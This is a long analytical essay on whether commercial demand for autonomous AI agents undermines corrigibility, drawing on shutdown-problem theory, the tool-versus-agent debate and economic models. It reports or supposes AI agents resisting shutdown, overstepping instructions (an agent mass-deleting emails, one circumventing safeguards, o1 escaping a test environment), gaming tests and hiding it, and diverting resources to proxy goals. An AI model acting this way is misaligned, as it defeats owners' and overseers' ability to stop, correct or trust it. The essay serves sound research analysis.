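# Demand for autonomous AI as a pressure against corrigibility

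## Corrigibility, autonomy and the ways buyers can affect them

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown by the people responsible for it. Since 2014 researchers have treated it mainly as the design problem of building a capable system that does not resist being shut down. Customers now pay for AI agents, which use tools or accounts to take actions over many steps. Corrigibility therefore also has a commercial side, because the qualities that users, developers and investors like in an agent may make it harder to stop.

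Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in the United States on 8 September 2026, is a fair example of what people are buying. An owner can connect an email account and a payment method, ask Muse to sell a car, and close the app. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the agent keeps working on its own cloud computer, where it can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate. It checks with the owner before it sends an email or buys anything, and it pays with a one-time card number. Lacsina (2026) reports in *Meta's new AI can read your emails* that it can also write code and make tools it needs for a task. The owner presumably wants the agent to get on with the job unattended and to stop if told to.

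### What corrigibility means

In October 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, released the paper that introduced the concept of corrigibility. Rob Miles had suggested the word that May in an online discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the paper. The abstract, reproduced in MIRI's *New paper* (2014), defines a corrigible system as one that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention".

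*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out four requirements for a corrigible system. The system must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, it should tend to repair the damage or at least tell them about it. It must also preserve their ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new systems, so any agent it creates must be corrigible too.

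Agents are not corrigible by default, because an agent with almost any goal can achieve more of it by staying switched on. Soares and colleagues examined an obvious fix, which is to score the agent on its task if nobody presses the shutdown button and give it a fixed score for shutting down if somebody does. The fixed score is hard to choose. Suppose, for illustration, that the task is worth 10 points to the agent, shutting down is worth 4, and there is an even chance that the programmers press the button. If the agent leaves them alone, it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 points. If it could give up one point of task value to persuade them not to press the button, and this cut the chance of a press to one in ten, it would expect 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5 points, so it would choose to persuade them.

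A shutdown score of 20 causes the opposite problem. Leaving the programmers alone now yields 15 points. Provoking them, which again loses one point, raises the chance that they press the button to nine in ten and yields 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9. A score of exactly 10 removes both incentives in this toy case, but the paper sets five conditions for a full solution and presents no design known to meet them all.

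Four of those conditions concern the button and any new agents that the system builds. The fifth is that the agent should otherwise pursue its normal goal, which makes usefulness a separate condition. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) makes the same distinction, calling an agent "shutdownable" if it shuts down when people want it to and "useful" if it otherwise pursues goals competently. Shutdownability is narrower than corrigibility, which also covers repairing the button and accepting modification. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, is shutdownable because it doesn't represent the possibility of being turned off. More powerful agents may represent it, and Thornley proves theorems suggesting a trade-off between an agent's patience and its shutdownability. A footnote adds that if engineers can't make a shutdownable agent that is also useful, developers might choose to build useful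 ones that aren't shutdownable.

Harmlessness is also distinct from corrigibility, and a buyer could want either without the other. Nayebi (2026) describes corrigibility as a more "universally neutral" target than trying to specify everything humans value. A corrigible agent might write a fraudulent email on request, and stop halfway through when its user changes their mind. A harmless agent would refuse to write the email, but it might also refuse an update it judged harmful.

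### Four things sold as autonomy

In the strict sense, autonomy is how much an agent does without a person approving or directing each step. A rough measure is the number of approval prompts, the requests an agent shows its user before it acts. Meta's agent Muse asks before sending emails or making purchases but completes more "low-risk" tasks without approval, according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*.

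Sellers often conflate autonomy with initiative, which means starting useful actions that nobody asked for. OpenAI writes in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that its agents, called Dots, "find ways to help before you ask". In one example, a dot notices a $300 price cut on a television its owner bought a few weeks ago and checks the shop's price-match policy. The dot shows a lot of initiative but little autonomy, because it starts a refund request only once the owner approves.

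OpenClaw is a free AI agent that people install on their own machines. By default, it runs every 30 minutes, reads a checklist and decides whether anything needs doing. *The Lobster in the Machine* (2026), from UN University Campus Computing Centre, collects some users' stories about it. In one, the agent filed a legal rebuttal to an insurance denial without being asked. In another, it set up a dating profile for its owner and began screening matches.

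Persistence means continuing towards a goal when obstacles arise, instead of stopping or asking. It makes an overnight agent useful, since most tasks hit an obstacle somewhere. It is also the quality most closely tied to the shutdown problem, because an agent can treat a safeguard as another obstacle. An agent that works around a broken web form needs some way to distinguish a fault like that from a refusal. Lacsina relays a Reuters report, based on internal Meta posts, that during testing of Muse an agent circumvented safeguards and exposed personal iCloud photos. Meta did not respond to Reuters about that incident, and the account does not establish why the agent did it.

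An AI can also have apparent agency, meaning that it shows signs of a self, such as feelings, wishes or a stable character, whether or not anything lies behind them. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* notes that Muse users can name their agent, choose its avatar and adjust how proactive it is. Meta promises that talking to the agent works just like messaging another person. A name and a face may make the owner less willing to delete the agent, even though they don't make it any better at selling a car.

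### How stopping can fail

Theorists worry about models that resist correction or shutdown. Soares and colleagues write that a capable system could disable its shutdown code, physically block the shutdown button, manipulate its programmers, or build new agents that have no button. Thornley adds that it could copy itself to new servers. An agent that copied itself because its owner was about to cancel the car sale would be a clear example.

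In one well-known incident, an AI agent was probably not resisting its user, though it looked that way. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she said so. It behaved well for weeks on a test inbox. When she connected her main inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails (TechBriefly, *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director*, 2026). Yue's post of 23 February 2026 (reproduced in Willison, 2026) includes screenshots of her messages to the agent while it ran a command labelled "Nuclear option". She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

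Yue's explanation, reported in Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, is that the larger inbox triggered compaction, in which agent software condenses its record of a long session to make room and can lose instructions. If she is right, the agent was not protecting itself or its goal. The effect on her inbox was the same either way, but the cause matters to the argument about demand. A company can fix a lost instruction without giving up anything that buyers like, while resistance that grew out of persistence would be harder to remove.

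Stopping can also fail because the user is not watching, or watches without pressing stop. In another OpenClaw story collected by the UN University Campus Computing Centre, an agent negotiated $4,200 off the price of a car by email while its owner slept. The result was good, but nobody could have stepped in if the negotiation had gone badly. Users who are awake also stop paying attention. In *Blame My AI Agent*, Siegler (2026) writes cheerfully that agents now control his inbox, and expects "my AI agent didn't flag this for me" to become a standard excuse. In such cases, an agent can be perfectly obedient and still continue past the point where its owner would have stopped it if they had looked.

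Finally, a provider may be able to withdraw a system but unwilling to bear the commercial cost. OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, but restored it for paying subscribers within days after users protested.

### How demand could lead to these failures

Buyers can end up with an unstoppable agent without wanting one, most simply through their effect on which products survive. OpenClaw collected 60,000 stars (a kind of public bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub in 72 hours. Meta and OpenAI then launched their personal agents within three weeks of each other, and *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) names a startup, Instinct, with a similar offering. If customers abandon the agents that interrupt them most, the cautious designs disappear without any company having decided against caution. This argument depends heavily on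 customers behaving that way. Stars record interest in a product, not whether people would have liked OpenClaw less with a stop command that worked from a phone.

Demand also acts through default settings. OpenAI turns Dots on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise customers, and Meta decides which tasks are low-risk enough for Muse to do without asking. Users can change some of these defaults, but those who never open the settings get what the company chose. Forlini reports that OpenAI first sold Dots only to subscribers on its $100-a-month plan and worked with these "really eager early adopters" to make the product more reliable and capable before opening it to the $20 plan in December 2026. So the customers keenest on agents were the first to influence how Dots behave for everyone else.

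The third route is through what training rewards, and it is the one that could change the model's own dispositions. Developers train models towards responses that people prefer, or towards success on tasks. OpenAI now tracks its agents with an evaluation called LifeVal, which covers errands such as booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists. There is nothing wrong with measuring this, but a model trained hard to finish errands, with little reward for breaking one off when told, might learn to treat stopping as failure.

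The last route is the cost of switching an agent off. The UN University Campus Computing Centre describes Felix, an OpenClaw agent that has earned over $100,000 in revenue without daily human oversight. Pausing Felix to check its work could mean losing sales. Providers face a similar problem. Forlini cites reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year and is struggling to raise $20 billion. A company in that position has strong reasons not to withdraw something that subscribers pay for. Default settings and these costs could leave even a fully corrigible agent running, because nobody stops it.

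### Four positions

Opinions on where this leads differ partly over facts and partly over what ought to happen.

- Demand erodes shutdownability, because buyers reward agents that keep going and the companies that supply them outsell those whose agents stop and ask.
- Buyers will insist on obedience, because an agent that ignores its owner is a defective product and people who have had Yue's experience will not pay for it twice.
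- Companies can sell autonomy and shutdownability together, because an agent can do a great deal unsupervised and still stop on command.
- Providers should not be free to switch off every AI system at will, because users may depend on some of them, or the systems themselves may have interests that count.

Existing products and theoretical work support the case for selling autonomy and corrigibility together. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* puts "Dots can work on their own" and "You're always in control" on the same page. In *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, about an earlier product, OpenAI tells users that they can pause a task, or stop it entirely and keep the partial results. The off-switch game, a theoretical model, describes a robot that can gain by letting a human turn it off. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2026 conference paper, presents a way to construct a corrigible version of nearly any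 goal without sacrificing performance. Its tests used simple grid worlds and prompted language models, which are far from an agent that can spend money and work overnight unsupervised.

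## The argument that demand for autonomy makes AI harder to shut down

People who think demand will erode shutdownability often start from the older question of whether advanced AI needs to act in the world at all. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised MIRI for neglecting the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide whether to follow it. An agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the best action itself. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work like Google Maps by default. A tool of that kind hardly needs a shutdown button, because it affects the world only when somebody acts on its answer.

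The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this arrangement would not last. In Gwern's view, tools would lose to agents because they would get less done and be less intelligent. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) dates the essay to 2016.

### Why agents might outcompete tools

Gwern's economic argument depends on people being slow. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, speeding up one part of a process brings diminishing gains because the other parts still take as long as before. Gwern imagines a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision. However fast the program becomes, the firm can at most double its trading speed unless it removes the overseer.

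The pressure to remove people also grows as the AI improves. Suppose software takes nine hours to do a job and a person takes one hour to check it. Removing the check saves a tenth of the time, which may not be worth the risk. If better software then does its part in one hour, and the person checks as quickly and as well as before, removing the check saves half the time.

People also make mistakes. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Players later left most of the game to the program and picked among its suggestions. Gwern writes that from about 2007, human errors, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games. Overseers who rarely intervene also lose their skill, like drivers who follow GPS directions, until their corrections do more harm than good.

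Chess probably makes the argument look stronger than it is. Both players want checkmate, so a human override is either a better move or a worse one. When an agent handles somebody's email, an override often gives it information about what the owner wants, and the owner is the authority on that however fast the agent gets.

Gwern also argues that autonomous agents are "what we and the free market want", because people would rather get to their destination without driving than receive good advice about the route, and would rather have a machine that makes money than excellent advice on which stock to buy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) restates this as a selection effect: people pay for outcomes, and an agent pursues an outcome such as happier customers, while a tool sends the email it is told to send. Gwern concedes that regulation, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters may slow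 or even stop adoption, but expects the pressure never to go away.

Gwern argues that agents are cleverer than tools, which removes a reason some buyers would have had to put up with a tool's extra work. An agent can do anything a tool can by taking no action except answering, so with enough training it should at least match the tool. It should do better where actions help, and Gwern counts choosing what to learn from as an action.

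A program that chooses its own examples can need far fewer of them. Suppose it has to find a cut-off on a scale from 0 to 1. With randomly chosen labelled examples, it needs roughly 1,000 to place the cut-off to within a thousandth. If it can choose, it can request the label of the midpoint, discard half of the scale and repeat. Ten labels are enough, because ten halvings divide the scale into 1,024 parts. Gwern cites the general result for a toy problem, in which the number of examples needed for an error of ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

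Choosing how to allocate computation brings similar gains, since a program can use more computation on the hard parts of a problem and skip the easy ones. Gwern's other example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. It reached professional strength by learning to predict the moves in records of human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that weren't in those records.

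Anyone who sticks with tool AIs therefore competes against people whose systems act faster and are more intelligent, which is why Gwern calls reliance on tools a "highly unstable equilibrium". Some people will always choose agent AIs, and even if they are a minority, the rest then have to keep up.

The economic argument supports the claim that demand for autonomy makes AI harder to shut down better than the argument about intelligence does. Gwern uses "agency" for everything from choosing training photos to flying a drone. A program that selects more cat pictures to train on, or spends longer on a hard question, has no way to interfere with its off switch. A developer could get many of these gains in intelligence during training and still sell a tool, but customers who want the work done for them need an agent.

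Gwern has turned out to be right that companies would build agents. A commenter in the 2023 forum discussion *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* already thought so, because developers were turning text generators into agents as fast as they could. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes agents that pursue goals with much less human oversight, and cites an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks they can complete doubles about every seven months.

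### Barak's objection: specialisation

The computer scientist Boaz Barak doubts that tools and agents are rivals. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), he compares intelligence to physical strength. He is much weaker than a champion strongwoman, but with a forklift he can lift more than she can, and that strength belongs to him and the machine together. A language model trained to predict text could do the same for intelligence. It solves problems without having goals of its own, and a person or an agent can use it.

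In the comments below the post, Barak applies this to Gwern's essay. He writes that the relation between tools and agents is "not so much about competition but specialization". He argues that predicting fixed data is the most efficient way to turn computation into intelligence, because a model cannot take trillions of training steps if it has to act and wait for a reward at each one. He estimates that 99.9% of the computation behind GPT-3.5 went into the predictor, which is the tool, and that a light "adapter" then turned it into a chatbot, which is the agent.

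Eric Drexler, a longstanding advocate of specialised AI, goes further. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* reports his suggestion that research carried out by more and more AI tools could become superhuman without containing any agent. But the review also raises the worry that competing organisations will find it hard to resist building agents, even if safe tools are possible. It adds that a collection of tools might behave like an agent even if none of its parts does.

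Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, gave Barak much the same reply. He argued that training a model to predict text may well produce intelligence without agency, but developers can easily turn the model into an agent, and competition pushes them to do it. He pointed to AutoGPT, a 2023 program that let a language model work through a task step by step.

Barak had already granted most of this. He agrees that agents are useful and that people will build them, and he doesn't argue that humans must always stay in the loop. His objection weakens Gwern's claim that agents will be more intelligent but not the economic claim, since customers buy the predictive model and the agent layer that directs it as one product. Developers have also relied more on reinforcement learning since 2023, so prediction's share of the computation is probably smaller now. The exact share matters little for shutdownability,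 because even a thin agent layer could determine whether the whole system stops when its owner tells it to.

### Competition among developers and their customers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make a more direct claim about demand in the online supplements to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, they write that laboratories are trying to make AI agentic because it makes business sense: "Their users want it. Their investors are excited about ..." They cite a January 2025 blog post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that agents might join the workforce that year, and a Microsoft conference devoted to the "age of AI agents". Both examples come from companies that sell AI, so they are better evidence of what those companies hoped to sell than of what users wanted.

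Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that customers can end up with a driven AI by asking only for a capable one. In *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, they note that some models have been a bit lazy and that the laboratories retrained them to push harder. They think it is hard to separate useful work from perseverance, and expect this to get harder as tasks do. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, they consider a series of medical problems. They say they don't know whether some simple drug discoveries would be enough to cure Alzheimer's disease, but they think curing ageing would take an AI dogged enough to work out what it needs to learn and run its own experiments.

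Their best example is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment during a security exercise to fix a broken test. OpenAI had trained it to solve puzzles in general, not to hack. They also discuss Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers instead of solving the problem and, according to users, sometimes hid that it had done so. This is a fair example of how rewarding success can produce behaviour that neither Anthropic nor its customers wanted, although o1 and Claude were not resisting shutdown.

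*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that as AI systems get better at investment, supply chains and other business decisions, firms come under pressure to hand those decisions over to them. Companies that insist on strict human oversight would probably fall behind, perhaps until they could no longer compete. AI labour also appeals to firms because it works without rest, can be copied for the price of computing power, and isn't subject to the minimum wages, safety standards and payroll contributions that come with employees. Firms that expect to automate a job also have less reason to train people for it, which presumably leaves fewer people who could take the work back.

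*Gradual Disempowerment* argues more broadly that economies serve people partly because they need people's labour and spending. Labour receives about 60% of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If AI takes over the work, people will earn less and have less influence as customers. Companies made rich by AI could use their money to shape policy and public opinion. States funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to citizens. Demand for autonomous AI may therefore start with human buyers, but it could continue after those buyers have little economic influence left.

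On this account, whoever switches off their AI systems first loses business to a rival, so people stop doing it and AI becomes harder to shut down. This could happen even if every system were perfectly obedient. Kulveit and colleagues say explicitly that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough.

The prediction about oversight is plausible when a person has to approve every decision, because that takes time every day. An off switch is almost no burden until somebody uses it. Competition should therefore give firms a much stronger reason to remove approval prompts than off switches, at least until a firm depends so heavily on its AI that an hour's pause is expensive.

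### Thornley's theorems and the price of patience

Whether an agent would leave the shutdown button alone depends on its preferences. Thornley models an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. The chance of a press depends on which option the agent chooses.

Soares and colleagues found a problem with shutdown scores, and Thornley's First Theorem extends it to a wider class of agents. An agent that prefers the shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and one that prefers shutdown will try to cause it. The theorem makes modest assumptions, including that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, likes better odds of an outcome it prefers, has consistent preferences, and does not mind tampering with the button in itself.

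The Second Theorem shows why the obvious fix, an agent that doesn't care whether the button is pressed, is hard to combine with usefulness. Thornley imagines an agent whose job is to discover facts, and which can find between zero and five of them in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer when the runs are equally long. Suppose it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and three in a long run. It prefers four facts in a short run to three in a short run, so it must also prefer four in a short run to three in a long run. By the same reasoning, each short outcome can tie with at most one long outcome. At most six of the 36 possible pairs can therefore be ties, and the agent has a preference in the other 30 or more. If the button decides which kind of run it gets, it will often care whether the button is pressed.

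Tampering takes time and resources that the agent could spend on its task, but this may not be enough to deter it. According to the Third Theorem, patient agents will often tamper anyway, and the more patient they are, the more they will sacrifice to do so.

Thornley again uses the fact-finding agent. A useful agent should prefer finding no facts in the first period and 101 in the second to finding 50 in the first and none in the second. Suppose it also sees no value in staying on for a period in which it finds nothing. Then it values finding 50 facts followed by an empty period the same as finding 50 facts followed by shutdown. It therefore prefers finding no facts in the first period and 101 in the second to finding 50 and then being shut down, so it would give up 50 facts to stop people from pressing the shutdown button.

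A discounted sum illustrates how quickly this grows, though it is not part of Thornley's proof, which assumes no particular discount rate. Suppose an agent earns 1 point in every period it stays on and nothing after shutdown. It values a point in the next period at d points now, a point in the period after that at d², and so on. Staying on beyond the present period is then worth d + d² + d³ + …, which equals d/(1 − d).

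| Discount factor d | Value of staying on |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 |

If disabling the shutdown button loses an agent 5 points, the agent with a discount factor of 0.5 leaves it alone, and the agents with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99 disable it. Staying on is worth eleven times as much to the agent at 0.99 as to the agent at 0.9.

The theorems bear on market demand because, Thornley argues, an agent must be at least a little patient to be useful, and more patience generally allows it to be more useful. For example, an owner who asks an agent to sell a car wants it to turn down a poor offer today for a better one next week. Developers could deliberately train impatient agents, which Thornley thinks is a promising idea, but each increase in impatience makes them somewhat less useful. The question would then be whether people can make tampering require a greater sacrifice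 than the agent will accept.

Developers could also train an agent to dislike tampering with its shutdown button, but Thornley doubts that they could rely on this. An agent punished in training for blocking the button might learn to avoid only that method. It might still mislead its owner, build a decoy button or get another agent to interfere. Even an agent with a general aversion to tampering might do it if the opportunity were big enough.

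Under the theorems, some useful agents might try to cause their own shutdown rather than resist it. That would inconvenience customers, but it isn't the failure that worries people. Thornley also presents the theorems as a guide to finding a solution, because an agent that reliably neither prevents nor causes the pressing of its shutdown button must violate at least one of their conditions. He proposes dropping the condition that an agent can always rank any two options or call them equal.

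### From buying agents to resisting shutdown

Gwern explains why people would buy agents, and Thornley explains why some agents would tamper with a button. Somebody could accept both arguments and still deny that demand makes AI harder to shut down. Several further premises have to fill the gap:

- The agent's goals reach past the moment of shutdown. An agent that cares only about today's errands loses nothing if its owner switches it off tonight.
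- The agent represents shutdown as something that might happen, and it has some means of affecting it.
- Persistence against ordinary obstacles carries over to people who try to stop the agent.
- Developers cannot train a dependable exception for shutdown, or they leave it out because it would cost sales.
- Buyers do not punish the loss of control enough to reverse all this.

Longer tasks and wider access to accounts and computers make the first two more likely. An agent that works for weeks has more to lose from an interruption, and one with its own cloud computer has more ways to avoid it. But long tasks can still have an end, and an agent whose task finishes on Friday may need to work patiently until then without caring about anything that happens afterwards.

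Nate Soares defends the premise about persistence in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* (2023). Long tasks involve surprises that no plan can cover in advance, so a system that completes them has to keep returning to its target despite obstacles. Soares calls this "wanting" the target, a term he uses to describe behaviour without implying feelings. A system that is good at this notices obstacles and removes them. Soares argues that it would treat an attempt to shut it down as "just another obstacle", and would see the person making the attempt the same way.

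Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the argument uses "want" in two different senses. If a model "wants" X whenever it proposes good ways to get X on request, its user can change what it wants by typing a different request. The danger comes from wants that people cannot change, and success at long tasks doesn't prove that a system has any. Another commenter pointed out that a chess program plans very well but does nothing if its opponent tips over the board.

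Soares's answer depends on a separate claim, which is that a system is unlikely to end up pursuing exactly the target its developers trained it for or its users requested. Evolution, for example, selected humans for having descendants, but they came to want good meals and admiring friends, and later invented birth control. A new prompt would not redirect an AI whose goals had formed this way. Soares says he supports this separate claim with "even less argument" than the first. The disagreement is about whether a capable agent's goals are in its instructions, where the owner can change them, or in the trained model, where the owner cannot.

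Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”* that the kind of thinking that finds a clever way around a technical problem also finds a way around a programmer's safeguards, so they expect the trained model to get around its safeguards. They think developers can try to make an exception for shutdown, but that it would be fragile. Max Harms, who wants developers to train AI only for corrigibility, makes the stronger claim, in an interview with Robert Wiblin, that virtually every training run also rewards models for persisting, acquiring resources and not being shut down. If he is right, buyers' demand for results could directly shape a model's dispositions, and experiments can test whether it does.

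Everyday experience with language models has so far been less worrying than these arguments suggest. In the 2023 discussion of tools and agents, one commenter imagined telling a robot run by a language model to fill a cauldron, a task Soares had described in 2017 as very hard to specify. The commenter expected the robot to fill it without flooding the room and to stop if asked, but still thought power-seeking and deception were valid concerns. Filling a cauldron also takes only a few minutes, so the example is weak evidence of how an agent would respond if its owner cancelled a project it had spent a month on.

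The theory supports its premise about buyers least. Gwern's traveller, who wants to arrive without driving, has not asked for a car that ignores the brakes. Demand would make AI harder to shut down only if customers failed to notice they were losing control before they paid, or noticed and accepted it because their competitors had. Market penalties for disobedience could make both less likely.

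## The argument that buyers will insist on obedient AI

Summer Yue lost more than 200 emails because her OpenClaw agent didn't wait for her go-ahead. Some people expect market pressure to fix failures like this. They argue that customers won't keep paying for an agent that ignores them, so companies will have to make their agents obey.

Eli Tyre, who works for Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, predicted on the forum LessWrong that AI agents would be "very obedient". They would pursue goals in order to finish a task but have no lasting goals of their own. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 were still current models at the time, and a commenter objected that Tyre was extrapolating from agents so weak that they needed constant supervision. Tyre replied that the prediction was based on commercial incentives, because disobedience hurts an agent's commercial value so much that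 market pressure will either solve the problem or "try very hard and legibly fail". Tyre had introduced the forecast as a snapshot of what felt realistic, not as a considered position.

If companies could not make agents obey, the failure would still be useful, because complaints and cancelled contracts would show everyone else that the problem was hard, perhaps before agents became much more powerful. The awkward case for Tyre is an agent that disobeys but still sells well. Another commenter came close to describing one when they said that OpenAI's o3 model invented a citation or quotation almost every time they used it, though they had evidently kept using it.

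### Obedience as a selling point

*Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* gives a reason to think companies will aim for obedience rather than something more ambitious. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, can do most of the mental work people can.) The essay contrasts an AI that learns what people value and acts on it with one that learns what people tend to mean by their words and does what they say. It treats following instructions as part of corrigibility, which makes sense because an AI that follows instructions would stop when told to. In a later discussion, its author agreed that people will mostly spend money on AI that serves their own goals rather than humanity's, and called profit a powerful reason to build AI that follows instructions.

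Buyers who insist on obedience want an agent that obeys them, but a corrigible agent also accepts correction from others responsible for it, including its developer. A fraudster would pay for an agent that stops when he tells it to and ignores its developer's attempts to switch it off. Demand for obedience therefore protects shutdownability best when the buyer is the one who wants to shut the agent down.

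Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe a small experiment in which an agent made obvious mistakes. Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine for profit. Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and lost money over the month. Anthropic repeated the experiment months later with better models and a second AI agent acting as "CEO", and the results in its own offices improved substantially. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, however, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

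These mistakes appeared in the accounts within weeks, so an ordinary shopkeeper would have noticed them and either demanded a better agent or stopped using one. But Anthropic was running an experiment and had no customers to lose, so the improvement isn't evidence of market pressure. Some of the mistakes happened because Claude was too obliging and let shoppers talk it into deals that hurt the business. A seller who responded by making agents more compliant could make this problem worse.

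### Disobedience that buyers do not notice

The commenter who had challenged Tyre replied that markets punish disobedience only if somebody can detect it and it soon costs the user money, and that they may otherwise reward it. The commenter imagined an agent that works out how a credit-rating or fraud-detection system operates and then commits fraud on its user's behalf without being asked. The user sees only that payments go through smoothly and is probably delighted.

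Tyre's side has a reasonable answer for failures that hurt users visibly but rarely. A single customer may never see a fault that affects one user in a thousand, but a company with ten million customers could hear about it from ten thousand of them. Reviewers and rival companies also look for faults. The fraud case is harder because the user gains from the fraud and has no reason to complain, and the bank, which might catch it, doesn't choose the agent.

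The commenter also thought that testing would get harder. A model that changes only when its developer retrains it is fairly easy to test for disobedience. The commenter expected future agents to keep learning in use, become subtly disobedient, and have an explanation ready for why this had been good for the user. Eventually they would have enough power to stop pretending. The rebuttal doesn't depend on that last step, because unplanned disobedience can also go unnoticed.

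Fixed models have proved harder to check than the commenter assumed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. The report's main concern is that testers will miss dangerous capabilities, but a model that behaves differently under test could also look more obedient than it is.

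Buyers are especially poorly placed to penalize resistance to shutdown. Most owners seldom need to stop an agent in the middle of something important, so they have little chance to find out whether they could. Car buyers similarly can't tell from daily driving whether an airbag will open, so they rely on crash tests and legal standards.

### Pinter's model of agents that divert capacity

Markets might restrain a disobedient agent even if its owner can't. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, sets out how this could happen in an economic model. (Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.) Each firm gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent divides it between useful work and an unauthorised task that earns it a "proxy score", for instance by passing a performance test without producing the software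 the test was meant to check. The agent chooses the division that maximises

m × profit + proxy score,

where m is the share of profit that firms expect to keep after possible disasters. Each extra unit of diverted capacity adds less to the score than the one before. The owner knows all this but cannot enforce how the agent uses the capacity.

If agents everywhere divert more, firms have less AI doing useful work alongside their employees. They therefore want fewer employees, and wages fall until everyone has a job again. With useful AI scarcer and labour cheaper, an extra unit of useful AI adds more to profit. Because each agent partly cares about profit, this gives it a reason to stop diverting.

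In Pinter's illustrative example, output depends on useful capacity raised to the power 0.2. If agents halve the useful capacity, output and wages each fall by about 13%, and the value of an extra unit of useful capacity rises by about 74%. With wages unchanged, that value would have risen by about 59%, so most of the restraint comes from scarcity and the rest from cheaper labour.

The restraint can stop diversion altogether. If the agent places only a little weight on the proxy score, even the first unit of diversion costs more in profit than it gains in score, so the agent does not pursue the unauthorised task. An agent with slightly wrong goals may then behave exactly like an obedient one.

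But diversion can also harm other firms, for example when an agent damages systems the firms share. Pinter assumes that more total diversion raises the probability of a common loss that destroys part of everyone's output. The loss reduces profits but does not change the proxy score. As the loss becomes more likely, the agent expects to gain less from useful work, so it diverts more, which makes the loss more likely still.

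With Pinter's numbers, the same economy can settle into either of two stable outcomes. In the good one, agents divert about 3% of capacity, the chance of the common loss is about 14%, and people can expect to consume roughly 86% of what they would with no diversion. In the bad one, agents divert about 87%, the loss is nearly certain, and people can expect to consume less than 2%. Agents' expectations determine which outcome occurs, because an agent that expects others to divert a lot has little reason to work for profits that will probably disappear. The good outcome is rather fragile, since increasing the weight on the proxy score by less than a fifth eliminates it.

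Pinter chose stark numbers to make the point visible, including a common loss that destroys 99% of output. The paper also gives a condition that rules out more than one outcome. With the example's other numbers unchanged, both outcomes can exist only if diverting a tenth of all capacity creates at least about a one in four chance of that loss. Pinter asked frontier language models for more plausible values, and their central answers implied a single outcome with relatively little diversion. This is mildly reassuring at best, since the estimates are AI systems' opinions about how far AI systems would misbehave.

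The result assumes that owners can't control how agents use capacity and that the common loss reduces profits by a larger proportion than the proxy score. If the loss reduced both by the same proportion, the feedback between risk and diversion would disappear, though diversion could still harm other firms. The discipline also requires an agent that cares about profit, because one that cared only about its score would divert all its capacity, whatever happened to wages.

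Firms in Pinter's model can't produce anything without AI, so unlike Tyre's customers, they can't refuse to buy disobedient agents. The restraint comes entirely from the agent's own calculation. Pinter's result is therefore a separate argument for market discipline, and it holds even if buyers have no choice of supplier.

In Pinter's model, owners decide how much capacity to install and how much to spend on checking their agents. Each owner treats the risk of the common loss as given, since one firm barely changes it. Owners can install too much AI in an economy with one sector, or too little in one of the sectors if there are two. More checking doesn't necessarily help. If every firm checks more, useful work expands and wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and partly undoes the effect on the agents. Firms can improve matters by moving some money from capacity to checking,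 but they would have to do it together.

### Tsoy's model of who pays for safety

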